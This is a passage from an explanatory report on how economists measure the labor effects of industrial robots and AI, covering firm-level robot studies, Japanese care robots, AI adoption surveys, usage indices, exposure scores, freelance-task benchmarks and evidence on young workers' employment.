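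In France, production workers' share of employment fell by 1.6 percentage points at firms that adopted robots, but the estimated change in their number was too uncertain to tell whether it rose or fell. The studies may disagree partly because labor laws or definitions of production work differ, but they don't test this.

### A few firms have most of the robots

Only about 1% of French manufacturers bought robots between 2010 and 2015, but those firms accounted for 20% of the hours worked in manufacturing. The appendix to the French study breaks this down by firm size.

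| Workers in 2010 | Firms | Share that bought robots, 2010–2015 | Adopters' share of hours in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 5,000 | 21 | 57.1% | 78.0% |
| 250 to 5,000 | 1,114 | 15.2% | 21.3% |
| 10 to 250 | 19,975 | 1.9% | 4.2% |
| 10 or fewer | 34,280 | 0.1% | 0.2% |

In the Netherlands, robot adopters made up 0.5% of firms and employed 6.8% of workers. The Spanish survey counts every firm that uses robots, not only recent buyers. In its 2014 data, more than 20% of firms used robots, and these firms employed more than 40% of the workers. About 60% of firms with more than 200 employees used robots, compared with almost 20% of smaller firms.

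National robot density averages firms that use robots with firms that have none. Spain had 160 robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers in 2016. If 40% of workers were in firms with robots, density averaged about 400 in those firms and was zero in the rest, and hardly any worker was in a factory with a density of 160. The survey covers large firms more fully than small ones, so the true share of workers in firms with robots may be lower than 40%, and the density in those firms higher than 400.

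Density also doesn't show whether robots are spreading to new firms or existing users are buying more. Suppose robot users employ 20% of a country's workers and have a density of 500, which makes national density 100. It doubles to 200 if firms with another 20% of the workers adopt robots at the same density, or if the original users double their stock. The number of people working alongside robots doubles only in the first case.

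An industry can have few robots even when many of its firms use them. In 2014, 32% of Spanish furniture makers used robots, the highest share of any industry except motor vehicles, at 55%. But the IFR counted only 419 robots in the whole wood and furniture sector, compared with 14,179 in motor vehicles. Despite the low count, many furniture workers may have seen a task move to a machine.

Concentration also affects the labor share. In French manufacturing, the labor share fell by 0.93 percentage points between 2010 and 2015, although it rose at the average firm. The decline came entirely from a shift among large firms, and robot adopters account for about 80% of that shift.

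The regional studies' assumption that all plants in an industry adopt robots to the same extent is therefore wrong for individual firms. The industry measure still has some value, since French adoption rates were about 50% higher in industries where other European countries had added the most robots. But a region with one large factory that uses robots can have the same predicted exposure as a region with fifty small factories that don't.

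### Robots in Japanese nursing homes

Factory robot density leaves out the robots and workers in services such as elder care. Japan has subsidized care robots since 2015 because it has too few care workers, and its government projects a shortage of 570,000 by 2040. *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector* (Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues, updated May 2026) covers 857 nursing homes that answered a national survey in 2017.

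About 26% of the homes used at least one robot, up from 17.6% a year earlier. The most common type, found in 14.9% of homes, monitors whether a resident has left the bed, has fallen or needs help. Transfer aids, some of which the care worker wears, help staff move a resident from bed to wheelchair and were in 7.7% of homes. Few of these machines would meet the ISO definition of an industrial robot, since the Japanese definition requires only that a machine senses, decides and acts.

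Japanese nursing homes with robots had 3–8% more staff than those without. To test whether robots were the reason, the economists used differences in prefectures' robot subsidies as an instrument. Prefectures typically paid half the price of a robot, up to about $1,000, but some planned to subsidize many more robots per home than others. Prefectures with and without subsidies had similar labor markets beforehand.

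By this method, adopting robots raised the number of care workers by 28% and of nurses by 39%. The whole increase was in "non-regular" staff, who have temporary or part-time contracts and fewer benefits, and the number of non-regular care workers roughly doubled. The estimates for regular staff were negative but not clearly different from zero. Managers of nursing homes with robots were less likely to report problems keeping staff.

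These employment gains are hard to take at face value. The average home had 42 care workers, so a 28% increase is about 12 people, a lot for a home to hire because of a few bed monitors. Homes were nearly full and their revenue didn't clearly rise, so it isn't obvious how they would have paid the extra workers.

Homes may have replaced some full-time staff with several part-timers each. Headcount would then rise even if total hours did not, but the survey doesn't record hours. The World Economic Forum's *What we can learn from Japan's adoption of robots*, an earlier account of the study, reports that nurses' monthly wages fell, which fits this explanation. It suggests that more nurses moved to part-time work, or that monitoring robots made night shifts less burdensome.

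The evidence on tasks is clearer. Monitoring robots take over some of the night-time rounds in which staff check on each resident, and transfer aids reduce the lifting that injures care workers' backs. In a January 2020 survey of more than 700 managers, 85.7% agreed that wearable transfer robots reduce physical strain, and 72.1% agreed that monitoring robots relieve mental stress. The survey recorded managers' opinions and did not measure what staff do, but the responses suggest that robots took over parts of jobs without eliminating the jobs.

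The 2026 update still relies on the 2017 data because the economists consider that year a useful early stage, when most robots did one specific task. Newer systems combine monitoring with AI and care planning, which makes it harder to attribute staffing changes to robots alone. The survey also covers different homes each year, so the economists can't follow one home before and after it buys a robot.

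### What firm records leave out

Most firm records give a worker's occupation at best, not their daily tasks. The Dutch economists took occupations from labor force surveys up to ten years old and rarely changed a worker's classification afterwards, so a welder who now programs the welding robot would probably still count as a welder. If that person's pay rose, the data would show a gain for a directly affected worker but not the change of job.

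The Dutch estimates of the effect on employment follow people who already had jobs, so they leave out anyone, such as a school leaver, whom a firm would have hired if it had not bought a robot. German regional data suggest that this omission matters, because most of the adjustment there fell on young people.

Firms that close can distort the results even more. The French sample includes only firms active from 2010 to 2015. Suppose that in the ten-firm industry one competitor closes, the other seven keep 1,000 workers each, and the remaining two firms grow from 2,000 to 2,200 workers combined. Industry employment falls 8%, from 10,000 to 9,200, but a study of the nine surviving firms would show a gain of 2.2%, from 9,000 to 9,200. Koch and colleagues found weak evidence that Spanish firms without robots were more likely to close as robots spread in their industry.

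These comparisons also leave out effects on the rest of the economy. French exporters that adopted robots cut their export prices by an estimated 1–6%, although the smaller estimates are not clearly different from zero. The French loss of 3.2% excludes any jobs that these lower prices created elsewhere and any lost in shops and restaurants near shrinking competitors, so it can't show whether robots reduced employment in France as a whole.

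## Which indicators show how much work AI is doing?

Economists could trace robots to individual firms because companies ship and install them and sometimes declare them to customs. Most AI leaves no such records. An accounting firm that starts drafting letters with a chatbot does not add to the robot stock.

AI also mostly does work that robots don't. *Where can AI be used?* (Cai, YeckehZaare and colleagues, 2026) sorts 13,275 AI applications and 20.8 million robots by the work activities they help perform. By market value, 72% of the total goes into handling information, such as writing and analysis, and only 12% into physical activities. The 12% overstates AI's share of physical work, because the paper counts every robot in the IFR's data as AI, including any that only repeat a fixed program.

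Measuring how much work AI does therefore requires other indicators. The main candidates are counts of AI capital, surveys of adoption, records of how people use AI, scores of what it could do, and tests of AI on paid jobs.

### AI as capital

The official statistic most similar to robot density is information-technology capital per hour worked. Statisticians add up the value of the computers, communications equipment and software in use, adjust it for price changes and divide it by hours worked. Like robot density, the ratio rises when a firm lays people off.

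Computers have no natural unit, so statisticians have to add them up by value, and the result depends on the price index. The US index for information processing equipment, which Cette and colleagues applied to robots, fell by 70% between 1990 and 2005. A firm that spent $1,000 per worker in both years got 3.3 times as much equipment in 2005. If prices really fell by 80%, it got five times as much. A robot count avoids this uncertainty by ignoring quality, which makes it cruder but easier to interpret.

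AI is even harder to measure because most firms rent it. Many pay by the *token*, a chunk of text a few characters long that a language model reads or writes. For example, a consulting firm that uses AI to write reports might pay less per token in the second year, while a newer model uses more tokens to check its own work.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per million tokens | $10 | $2 | −80% |
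| Tokens used | 10 billion | 30 billion | +200% |
| Spending | $100,000 | $60,000 | −40% |
| Tokens per report | 1 million | 2 million | +100% |
| Reports written | 10,000 | 15,000 | +50% |

AI did 50% more work, but spending fell and token use tripled. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a note for the Federal Reserve, lists the price and quantity of tokens customers use as a subject that needs more research.

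Software investment figures leave out much AI use. National accounts usually treat a monthly AI subscription as a purchased service, not as investment. They value software that a firm writes for itself at its production cost, which is mostly programmers' pay. If AI lets a firm write the same program with half as many programmers, recorded investment could fall by nearly half, even though AI did much of the work.

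Investment in AI companies is an even less direct measure of work. In *The Agentic Economy*, Gondauri and Batiashvili (2026) set the stock of industrial robots beside the $252.3 billion of corporate AI investment in 2024, a figure from Stanford's AI Index. They call the investment figure a signal of where capital is going, not a direct measure of productive capital. That caution is justified because the total includes mergers and purchases of stakes, which change who owns an AI company without adding servers.

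Chip counts would be a poor measure of how much work AI does in a country, though AI chips look easier to count because they are physical objects that a few companies make. A new chip may do several times the work of an old one, and some chips train future models and do no work for customers yet. Chips can also serve users anywhere. Suppose a country with 5 million workers hosts 500,000 AI chips that answer requests from three continents, which gives it 1,000 chips per 10,000 workers. A neighboring country that hosts no chips would have a density of zero, even if its office workers used those chips all day. Robot statistics have a mild form of this problem when an integrator in one country builds a welding line for a plant in another, but AI chips would normally be counted in one country while serving users in others.

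The closest equivalent to robot density would be the number of AI agents per employee. An AI agent is a program that carries out multi-step tasks by itself. Suppose one company runs 500 agents for an hour a day, and another with the same number of employees runs 50 around the clock. The first has ten times as many agents per employee, but the second runs 1,200 agent-hours a day, compared with 500 at the first.

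The number of AI agents is an arbitrary measure, because one agent can split a job among forty copies of itself for ten minutes and then shut them down. Robots are easier to count, since they have an ISO definition and an assumed service life of 12 years. Data on the tasks that firms delegate to AI would be more useful than a count of agents, but Gondauri and Batiashvili note that no harmonized worldwide data of this kind exist.

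### Asking firms whether they use AI

Every two weeks the US Census Bureau sends its Business Trends and Outlook Survey to about 200,000 businesses, from a sample of 1.2 million. The bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) put the share of businesses using AI at 17% to 20% between December 2025 and May 2026. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultant's compilation of the Census data, puts it at 24.6% by early October and 25.0% for the two weeks to November 1.

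The measured share of firms using AI depends heavily on the wording of the question. Until the fall of 2025, the bureau asked whether a business had used AI in the last two weeks "in producing goods or services". In November 2025 it changed this to "in any of its business functions". Allen's growth figures imply that about 9.6% of firms were using AI in September under the old question. The Economic Innovation Group (EIG), a Washington think tank, reported a share of 17.3% in November under the new one. Most of that 80% increase in two months must come from the wording, since AI use had been growing by 68% a year.

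The change mattered most in manufacturing, where Allen's figures imply a jump from about 4.7% to 12.2%. Many factories were apparently using AI in the office but not on the production line. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that firms with AI most often used it in sales and marketing (52%), strategy and business development (45%) and IT (41%). Joining the series from before and after the change would be the same mistake as joining the old and new densities for China.

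The Census Bureau changed the question again in October 2026, after an executive order renamed AI. The bureau now asks whether a business used "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)". The software developer Simon Willison, who found the new wording, wondered in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (2026) whether the new term would affect the answers.

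The share of businesses saying they use AI hardly moved, from 24.6% to 24.2% and then 25.0%. But IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026) reports that 13.9% said they did not know, up from 10% or 11% at the end of 2025. It notes that nobody has established a link between this increase and the new name. If every unsure business were using AI, the true rate would be about 39%.

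### Firms or workers?

The Census Bureau's headline figure gives a bakery with three employees the same weight as a bank with 100,000. Most firms are small, but most jobs are in large firms, which use AI more. The table combines the distribution of firms and jobs from Allen's note with AI use by firm size from Willison's chart, averaged over the six surveys up to early October 2026.

| Employees | Share of firms | Share of jobs | Share of firms using AI |
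|---|---|---|---|
| 1–49 | 95% | 26.6% | about 23% |
| 50–99 | 2.6% | 7.6% | 27.9% |
| 100–249 | 1.5% | 9.7% | 33.5% |
| 250 or more | 0.9% | 56.2% | 40.7% |

The average is about 23% when weighted by firms and about 34% when weighted by jobs. The first figure describes businesses, and the second describes where people work. Robot density doesn't require a choice of weights because it divides total robots by total workers, but it doesn't show how concentrated the robots are.

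A large firm can answer yes because one department uses AI, so the second figure does not mean that 34% of workers use it. In the Real-Time Population Survey, which asks individuals, 41% of workers said in November 2025 that they used generative AI at work, but only 12% had used it every day of the previous week. A survey of executives that month found that 78% of jobs were at firms using AI.

Allen compared these surveys with the Census Bureau's figure of 18% for late 2025 and thinks the differences come mostly from who is in each sample and whether the unit is a firm or a worker. The working paper on AI diffusion puts the Census figure at 32% when weighted by jobs, which closes only 14 of the 60 points between the Census and executive surveys. Allen considers two other possible causes of the gap. Executives may know more about their firms than whoever fills in the Census form, or they may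 want to seem up to date.

European figures vary in the same way. Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, found that 19.95% of enterprises with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, up from 13.5% in 2024, according to Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus firms slow to adopt AI despite steady improvement* (2025). Ireland's Central Statistics Office reported almost the same average, 20.2%, but the share was 57.7% among large enterprises and 17.2% among small ones.

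A Eurobarometer survey in October 2026 put use at 42% among small and mid-sized European firms. The survey covered both AI and "algorithmic management", meaning digital systems that help managers assign and monitor work, with or without AI. Most users described their use as limited and experimental, according to The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (2026).

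Payment records don't depend on how survey respondents define AI. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED Blog post *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reported that more than half of all businesses paid for an AI product or service in September 2026.

The figure resembles the 55.9% in the index of Ramp, a company that processes business payments. Benaich (2026) points out in *AI adoption in 2026* that the index covers only the more than 85,000 businesses in Ramp's own transaction data. The index could be too high because these firms may well differ from the average business, and too low because it misses free chatbots and AI bundled with other software.

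None of these surveys shows how much work AI does, because they count each firm or worker only as a user or a non-user. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries and found that 69% of firms used AI. The executives used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week, which is less than 4% of a 40-hour week. Counting each company that uses AI as one unit has the same flaw as counting every robot as one unit.

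Unlike robot density, adoption rates don't rise when firms lay off workers, because a layoff doesn't change the number of firms. But an adoption rate can't exceed 100%, so it becomes less informative as it nears that limit. In Statistics Finland's *Of enterprises 55 per cent used artificial intelligence technologies in 2026* (2026), the share of all enterprises using AI rose 17 points in a year. In publishing and information technology, it was already 96%. AI could do ten times as much work in those industries next year, but the rate could rise by at most 4 points.

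### Reading the conversations

Companies that sell AI can see what their customers do with it. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, publishes some of this data in its Economic Index. Claude reads a sample of anonymized conversations and matches each to the closest task in O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database that describes about 20,000 tasks in more than 900 occupations. If a user pastes in a broken sales report and asks for a working formula, Claude might match the request to a bookkeeper's task, whatever the user's job is. Anthropic then calculates each task's share of the conversations.

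Claude also labels how the user and the model worked together. Anthropic calls the interaction *automation* if the user hands over the task and takes the result, or only passes back error messages until the result works. It calls the interaction *augmentation* if the user refines the work with Claude, asks for an explanation or has Claude check something the user made.

In September 2025, Anthropic reported that 77% of business use through its programming interface, which lets a company's software send requests to Claude directly, was automation. The share was about 50% on the Claude.ai website. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026), based on one week in February, found that augmentation had risen slightly on both the interface and the website.

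The automation and augmentation labels describe the conversation, not what would have happened without it. If a landlord has Claude translate a lease instead of paying a translator, and a student has it translate a song that nobody would have paid to translate, both conversations count as automation, but only the first takes work from anyone. When a lawyer spends an hour improving a contract with Claude, the conversation counts as augmentation, even if a junior colleague used to write the first draft. The automation share is a poor measure of task displacement because it can be too high or too low.

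According to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, 66% of the businesses that use AI say they use it only to augment tasks, whereas automation accounts for most of the requests in the usage data. Both findings could be true, because one company that sends a million invoices through Claude produces far more traffic than hundreds of firms where people occasionally ask for help with an email.

The index mostly gives shares, which are a poor guide to totals. If coding fell from 40% to 30% of conversations while the total number of conversations tripled, the number of coding conversations would still rise 2.25-fold. The March report found that the ten most common tasks on Claude.ai made up a smaller share of use in February than in November, but Claude could still have done more of all ten.

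In January 2026, Anthropic (2026) tried to add some of the missing detail by measuring each task's complexity, the skills involved, its purpose (work, study or personal), how much autonomy the user gave Claude and whether Claude succeeded. It obtained all of these measures by asking Claude questions about the transcripts, so errors in Claude's judgment of its own work end up in the data. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) added labels for what each conversation produced and separated chats and office tasks from use by other companies' software. It also included the first results of a survey of users, because transcripts don't show what happens after a session ends.

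Unlike robot density, usage records link the technology to particular tasks. But the Economic Index covers only one company's customers, so it misses people who use ChatGPT or Gemini. The mix of tasks on Claude may also be unusual, because coding makes up so much of its traffic. Conversations also vary in how much work they involve. Correcting a comma and writing a program over several hours can each count as one conversation, although the program may replace days of somebody's work.

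### Scoring what AI could do

Exposure scores start from the same list of tasks but usually don't include data on actual AI use. Raters (people or a language model) judge whether AI could help with each of an occupation's tasks. A common rule counts a task as exposed if a language model could at least halve the time it takes without lowering the quality. An occupation's score is the share of its tasks that are exposed, often weighted by importance. A national score is the average across occupations, weighted by the number of workers in each.

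Here is the calculation for an imaginary accounts clerk.

| Task | Weight in the job | Can AI do it? | How often AI succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entering invoices | 50% | Yes | 90% |
| Answering suppliers' questions | 30% | Yes | 60% |
| Settling disputes | 20% | No | 0% |

The clerk's exposure score is 80%. Taking the success rates into account lowers it to 63%:

0.5 × 90% + 0.3 × 60% = 63%

If the employers of a quarter of all such clerks have handed these tasks to AI, AI does about 16% of the occupation's work. The exposure score would be 80% even if no employer had done so and AI did none of the work.

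Anthropic made the second calculation for real occupations in its January 2026 report. It weighted the tasks people use Claude for by Claude's success rate and by their importance in the job. This changed which jobs looked most exposed. Claude could do large parts of the work of data entry keyers and database architects. It succeeded less often on tasks that would take a person longer, so occupations made up of long projects are less exposed than a simple list of tasks suggests.

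AI exposure is easy to confuse with *exposure to robots*, which economists calculate from the robots that industries actually bought, whereas AI exposure scores can be calculated without any purchases. These scores are closer to the instrument in Graetz and Michaels' study, which only predicted where robots would go. Many readers treat such predictions about AI as forecasts of job losses.

O\*NET's tasks are also hard to rate because many combine several activities. A task might involve collecting data, choosing a method and explaining the result to a client, and AI may be able to do only one of these. Cai and colleagues therefore broke the 20,950 task entries into 15,989 simpler activities and arranged them in hierarchies.

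They assume that if AI is useful for an activity such as writing, it is probably useful for more specific kinds of that activity, such as writing a report. They allow exceptions, such as writing a deeply personal love letter. They judge where AI is useful from the applications people have built, 92% of which fall into 6.8% of the activities.

That approach uses existing products as evidence instead of raters' opinions, but a missing product is hard to interpret. In one branch of 222 activities related to creating information, 123 had no application. AI might be bad at those activities, or nobody may have tried to sell a tool for them. A general chatbot may also already do them, since each chatbot counts as one application no matter how many things people use it for.

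Exposure scores go out of date whenever a better model appears, and a national average of them can fall when AI replaces workers. Suppose 40 of 100 workers are in jobs with a score of 80% and the other 60 are in jobs with a score of 20%, so the average is 44%. If AI then replaces 20 workers in the highly exposed jobs, the average falls to 35%, whereas the same layoffs would raise robot density because there would be fewer workers per robot.

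### Testing AI on paid jobs

The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tests AI agents instead of relying on raters' judgments. It uses 240 paid projects that freelancers had already completed, such as designs, videos and data analysis. An AI agent gets the same brief and files as the freelancer did. Human evaluators then compare the two results, and the score is the share of projects in which the AI's work is at least as good.

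The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025, or 6 of the 240 projects. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, or about 99 projects, according to Anthropic's announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. In the same table, Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored about 21%. The score therefore depends heavily on which model a customer uses.

An increase of this size can change whether it pays to use AI at all. Suppose a freelancer charges $600 for a project, while having AI attempt it and somebody check the result costs $80. If the AI fails, the client hires the freelancer after all. The expected cost per project is

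$80 + (1 − success rate) × $600

At a success rate of 2.5%, the client's expected cost is $665, so the client would do better to hire the freelancer from the start. At 41.3%, it is $432, a saving of 28%. The client breaks even at a success rate of about 13%. On these assumptions, all three models above would save clients money, but none of the agents tested in October 2025 would have.

The index avoids several faults of robot density. It does not depend on a count of workers, which can distort robot density, and it measures quality directly by comparing the AI's work with a professional's. It also covers whole paid projects, which are closer to labor substitution than a list of tasks is. But it does not measure how much AI is used, so a score of 41.3% would be the same whether every client had switched to AI or none had.

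The choice of projects matters too. The researchers left out projects that require talking to the client, physical work, or results that take months to judge. Most employees do some of these things every week. They also get incomplete instructions, ask colleagues to clarify them, and deal with the consequences of earlier decisions. A freelance project starts with a written brief and ends on delivery, which makes it unusually easy to hand over to a machine.

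The index also counts each project equally, whether it took a freelancer two hours or two hundred. Suppose half of 100 projects take 5 hours each and half take 55. If AI completes 35 of the short ones and 6 of the long ones, it scores 41% but has done 505 of the 3,000 hours of work, or 17%. If its successes were spread evenly across short and long projects, it would have done 41% of the hours. Weighting projects by hours or price would show which case is closer to the truth, but the index would still cover only the kinds of work that people buy from freelancers online.

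## Which labor-market data would show AI replacing workers?

Economists look for evidence of AI replacing workers in payrolls, tax registers, layoff announcements and job advertisements, because usage logs and test scores record what AI did but not what happened to the people who used to do that work. Two of the most detailed studies, based on American payrolls and Danish registers, find that employment of young people has fallen in the jobs most exposed to AI, but they reach different conclusions about whether AI is the reason.

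### Young workers on American payrolls

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) use records from the payroll company ADP. Their sample covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month, at firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. They sort occupations into five groups by AI exposure score and compare June 2026 with November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT.

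Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three:

0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81

Employment of young workers in jobs exposed to AI was 19% lower than it would have been if it had kept pace with less exposed jobs. The gap was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

The economists found no sign of widespread displacement. Total employment in the sample grew by about 6%, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Workers aged 22 to 25 made up less than 10% of the sample, and 57% of them were in exposed jobs. A gap of 21 percentage points in their employment therefore amounts to at most 1.2% of all jobs in the sample.

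Employment in a group can fall because more people leave or because firms hire fewer people. After 2022, young workers left jobs exposed to AI less often, but they also left other jobs less often, so the difference in employment between the two groups of jobs came from hiring. Robots had a similar effect in Germany, where factories kept their workers but hired fewer young people.

The type of AI use also mattered. The economists used Anthropic's labels to separate conversations that automate a task from those that help a person do it. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 10% for each additional standard deviation of automation in an occupation. Help from AI had no clear effect on this age group and was associated with slightly higher employment among workers in their forties. The labels are a rough guide to task displacement, but a general slump in office work would not obviously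 produce this pattern.

### Danish workers who use chatbots

An exposure score predicts where AI could be useful, but it doesn't measure whether workers use it. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard asked 25,000 workers at 7,000 Danish workplaces in late 2024 whether they used AI. They included software developers, journalists and office clerks, and all worked in one of 11 highly exposed occupations. Statistics Denmark linked the answers to monthly records of each person's earnings, hours and occupation.

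"Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects" compares changes in earnings and hours among chatbot users with changes among similar people who didn't use chatbots. By December 2024 the difference was close to zero, and the estimates rule out average effects larger than 2%. This was true even of people who used chatbots every day and reported large productivity gains.

Denmark had a similar decline in early-career employment in occupations exposed to AI, but workplaces that encouraged chatbots did not cut young staff more than other workplaces did. If AI were replacing young workers, the workplaces that encouraged its use should have been the first to need fewer of them.

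Chatbots still changed some users' work. About 17% of users at workplaces with AI initiatives had taken on new tasks, such as reviewing AI output, compared with 8% at other workplaces. Most users (85%) spent the time they saved on other parts of their job. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, reported average time savings of only 3%, which helps explain why hours and pay hardly moved.

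### Exposure or actual use?

Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare occupations, so they could mistake the effects of anything else that hurt office jobs after 2022 for effects of AI. Humlum and Vestergaard compare AI users with non-users, so they can't detect effects that AI has on both groups. For example, a company that hasn't adopted AI might stop hiring junior workers because it expects to need fewer of them, or because it is losing customers to a rival that has adopted it.

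Brynjolfsson and colleagues raise these objections to studies of adopters in general. They add that firms choose whether to adopt and that researchers measure adoption poorly. They can't settle the matter with their own data because ADP removes firms' names, so nobody can link the firms to records of AI use. Instead, they grouped American states by how much people there use Claude. Employment of young workers in the most exposed jobs fell by about 19% in the states with the heaviest use and fell least in the states with the lightest use.

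The Danish comparison of workplaces would also understate any effect of chatbots on employment, because about 40% of workers had used them even at workplaces that did nothing to promote them. Where the employer did promote them, the share was nearly twice as high. If chatbots cut employment by 10% in a workplace where everybody uses them, and proportionally less elsewhere, employment would fall by 8% where 80% of people use them and by 4% where 40% do. The comparison would then show a difference of only 4 percentage points. On the same assumption, an estimate that rules out a difference larger than 2 points still allows a 5% fall in employment from full use.

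Timing explains less of the difference between the Danish and American findings. The Danish data stop at the end of 2024, before AI agents could complete much paid work, and the American gap has widened since. But young people's employment had already fallen behind in both countries by then, and in Denmark the decline was unrelated to whether workplaces encouraged chatbot use. That is good evidence that something other than direct replacement by chatbots caused at least the early part of the decline.

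### Interest rates, remote work and degrees

Three other explanations for the American gap have supporters. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, remote work may have made firms less willing to train beginners, and the pandemic disrupted the education of recent graduates. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested each explanation by adding a measure of it for every occupation to their analysis. The table compares workers aged 22 to 25 in the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, using a sample of firms that goes back to 2018.

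| Allowing for | Employment in the most exposed jobs relative to the least exposed |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | −17.9 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 points |
| Remote work | −15.2 points |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 points |
| All three | −8.0 points (not significant) |

Interest rates explain almost nothing here, because occupations exposed to AI are on average less sensitive to rates than other occupations. Rates mostly affect work such as construction. But this measure of sensitivity comes from data before 2020 and may not capture how the 2022 rate increases affected office jobs.

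The economists Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job advertisements and found that remote work accounts for much of the link between AI exposure and hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied nearly the same method to payrolls and still found that exposure predicts a fall in the share of juniors among new hires, so the different data probably explain the disagreement.

The strongest objection is that controlling for education halves the estimate. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that this control may also remove some of the effect of AI, because language models are best at the written knowledge that universities teach. They also find a gap in occupations where few people have degrees. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (Dominski and Lee, 2025) supports this with figures that now run to early 2026. Among workers under 30 without a bachelor's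 degree, employment fell by about 15% in the occupations where AI exposure rose most and grew by about 2% where it rose least.

Another objection is that employment in jobs exposed to AI was already falling relative to other jobs before ChatGPT. Young people's relative employment in exposed jobs rose 13 points early in the pandemic, then fell 30. The first 13 points of that fall had reversed the earlier rise by late 2022. The other 17 came afterwards and are hard to explain as a return to normal, although a longer decline in demand for junior office workers could explain them.

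### Does the gap exist outside ADP's clients?

ADP's clients are larger than the average employer, and their staff are more exposed to AI. ADP's payroll data showed a 13-point gap between the most and least exposed young workers from 2022 to 2024. In the American Community Survey, a large government survey of households, the gap over the same period was only 2 points and not clearly different from zero.

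The two sources show similar gaps in professional, information and financial services, 21 points in the survey and 23 in the payrolls. They differ mostly in education, health and public administration, where the survey shows exposed jobs growing faster than others. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights the survey may explain part of the difference. The 19% figure is therefore reasonable evidence about office-based industries but not about the whole country.

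Later data are closer to the payroll data. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which uses the government's monthly household survey, reports a recent gap compatible in size with the one in ADP's data, though the definitions and dates differ. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite Census Bureau research based on employers' administrative records, which found fewer young people entering jobs in exposed industries. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reports that firms in Britain with high AI exposure slowed their hiring, particularly of junior workers.

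### Fewer jobs or lower pay?

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that base pay changed little with exposure to AI, for new recruits and for people who stayed in their jobs. Their data leave out bonuses and company shares, which make up a large part of pay in some of the most exposed occupations.

Sania Edlich and Torsten Slok of the investment firm Apollo found the reverse in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (2026), which compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025. They report that real wage growth fell by 6.7% after 2023 in the occupations where people use Claude most, while employment there did not change. They put the annual loss at $28 billion across 5.8 million workers, or about $4,800 each. That is 6.7% of a $72,000 salary, so the 6.7% seems to describe the level of pay, not its growth rate.

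The studies agree on total employment, because ADP's data also show no large loss when all ages are combined. They disagree about pay. In the Apollo result, the loss was 24.3% for service workers and zero for the highest earners, which is odd because high earners use AI more. Low-paid workers got unusually large raises when employers were short of staff in 2021 and 2022, so a return to normal raises might look like an effect of AI.

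Pay may respond to AI sooner for freelancers than for salaried workers. Four months after ChatGPT appeared, writing jobs on one freelance platform had fallen by 2% and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2%, according to research cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Demand for freelance machine-learning programmers rose by 24%, a small example of reinstatement.

### Layoffs that companies blame on AI

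Goldman Sachs economists Sarah Dong and Joseph Briggs counted 208,000 layoffs attributed to AI from May 2023 through October 2026, or about 5,000 a month, according to Lichtenberg's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). The count includes only cuts that a company announced and attributed to AI, so it excludes hiring freezes and teams that shrink as people leave.

The monthly number of job cuts blamed on AI varies far more than the technology does. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted 38,579 announced cuts blamed on AI in May 2026 and 1,265 in October, a 97% drop. Giella (2026) reports in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* that the AI total for 2026 had reached 142,393 by the end of November, or 21% of all announced cuts. Before the November figures came out, market and economic conditions had been the leading reason, at 130,531, so companies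 must have blamed AI for roughly 12,000 or more cuts in November alone.

A company's explanation for layoffs can overstate or understate the role of AI. Investors may prefer to hear about AI than about falling sales. Andy Challenger of the outplacement firm has pointed out that companies are also moving money from salaries to AI, whether or not AI does the work. A layoff made to free up that money is connected to AI even if no task has passed from a person to a machine.

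Other companies may replace people with AI and give a different reason. Briggs found that firms have historically saved automation layoffs for downturns, according to Lichtenberg's *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (2026). If that happens again, many of those layoffs will appear in the statistics under "economic conditions". The 208,000 therefore shows which companies cite AI and when, not the minimum number of workers AI has replaced.

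### Jobs that never appeared

In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, which studies job data, and RAISE US estimated that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than expected. They extended the job growth of 2005 to 2019 to the present, which gives 33.4 million jobs, and compared that with the actual 31.9 million (Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). Former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo co-founded RAISE US to help workers adapt to AI, and its partners include Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic (Boak, 2026, *AI is plowing through the workplace*).

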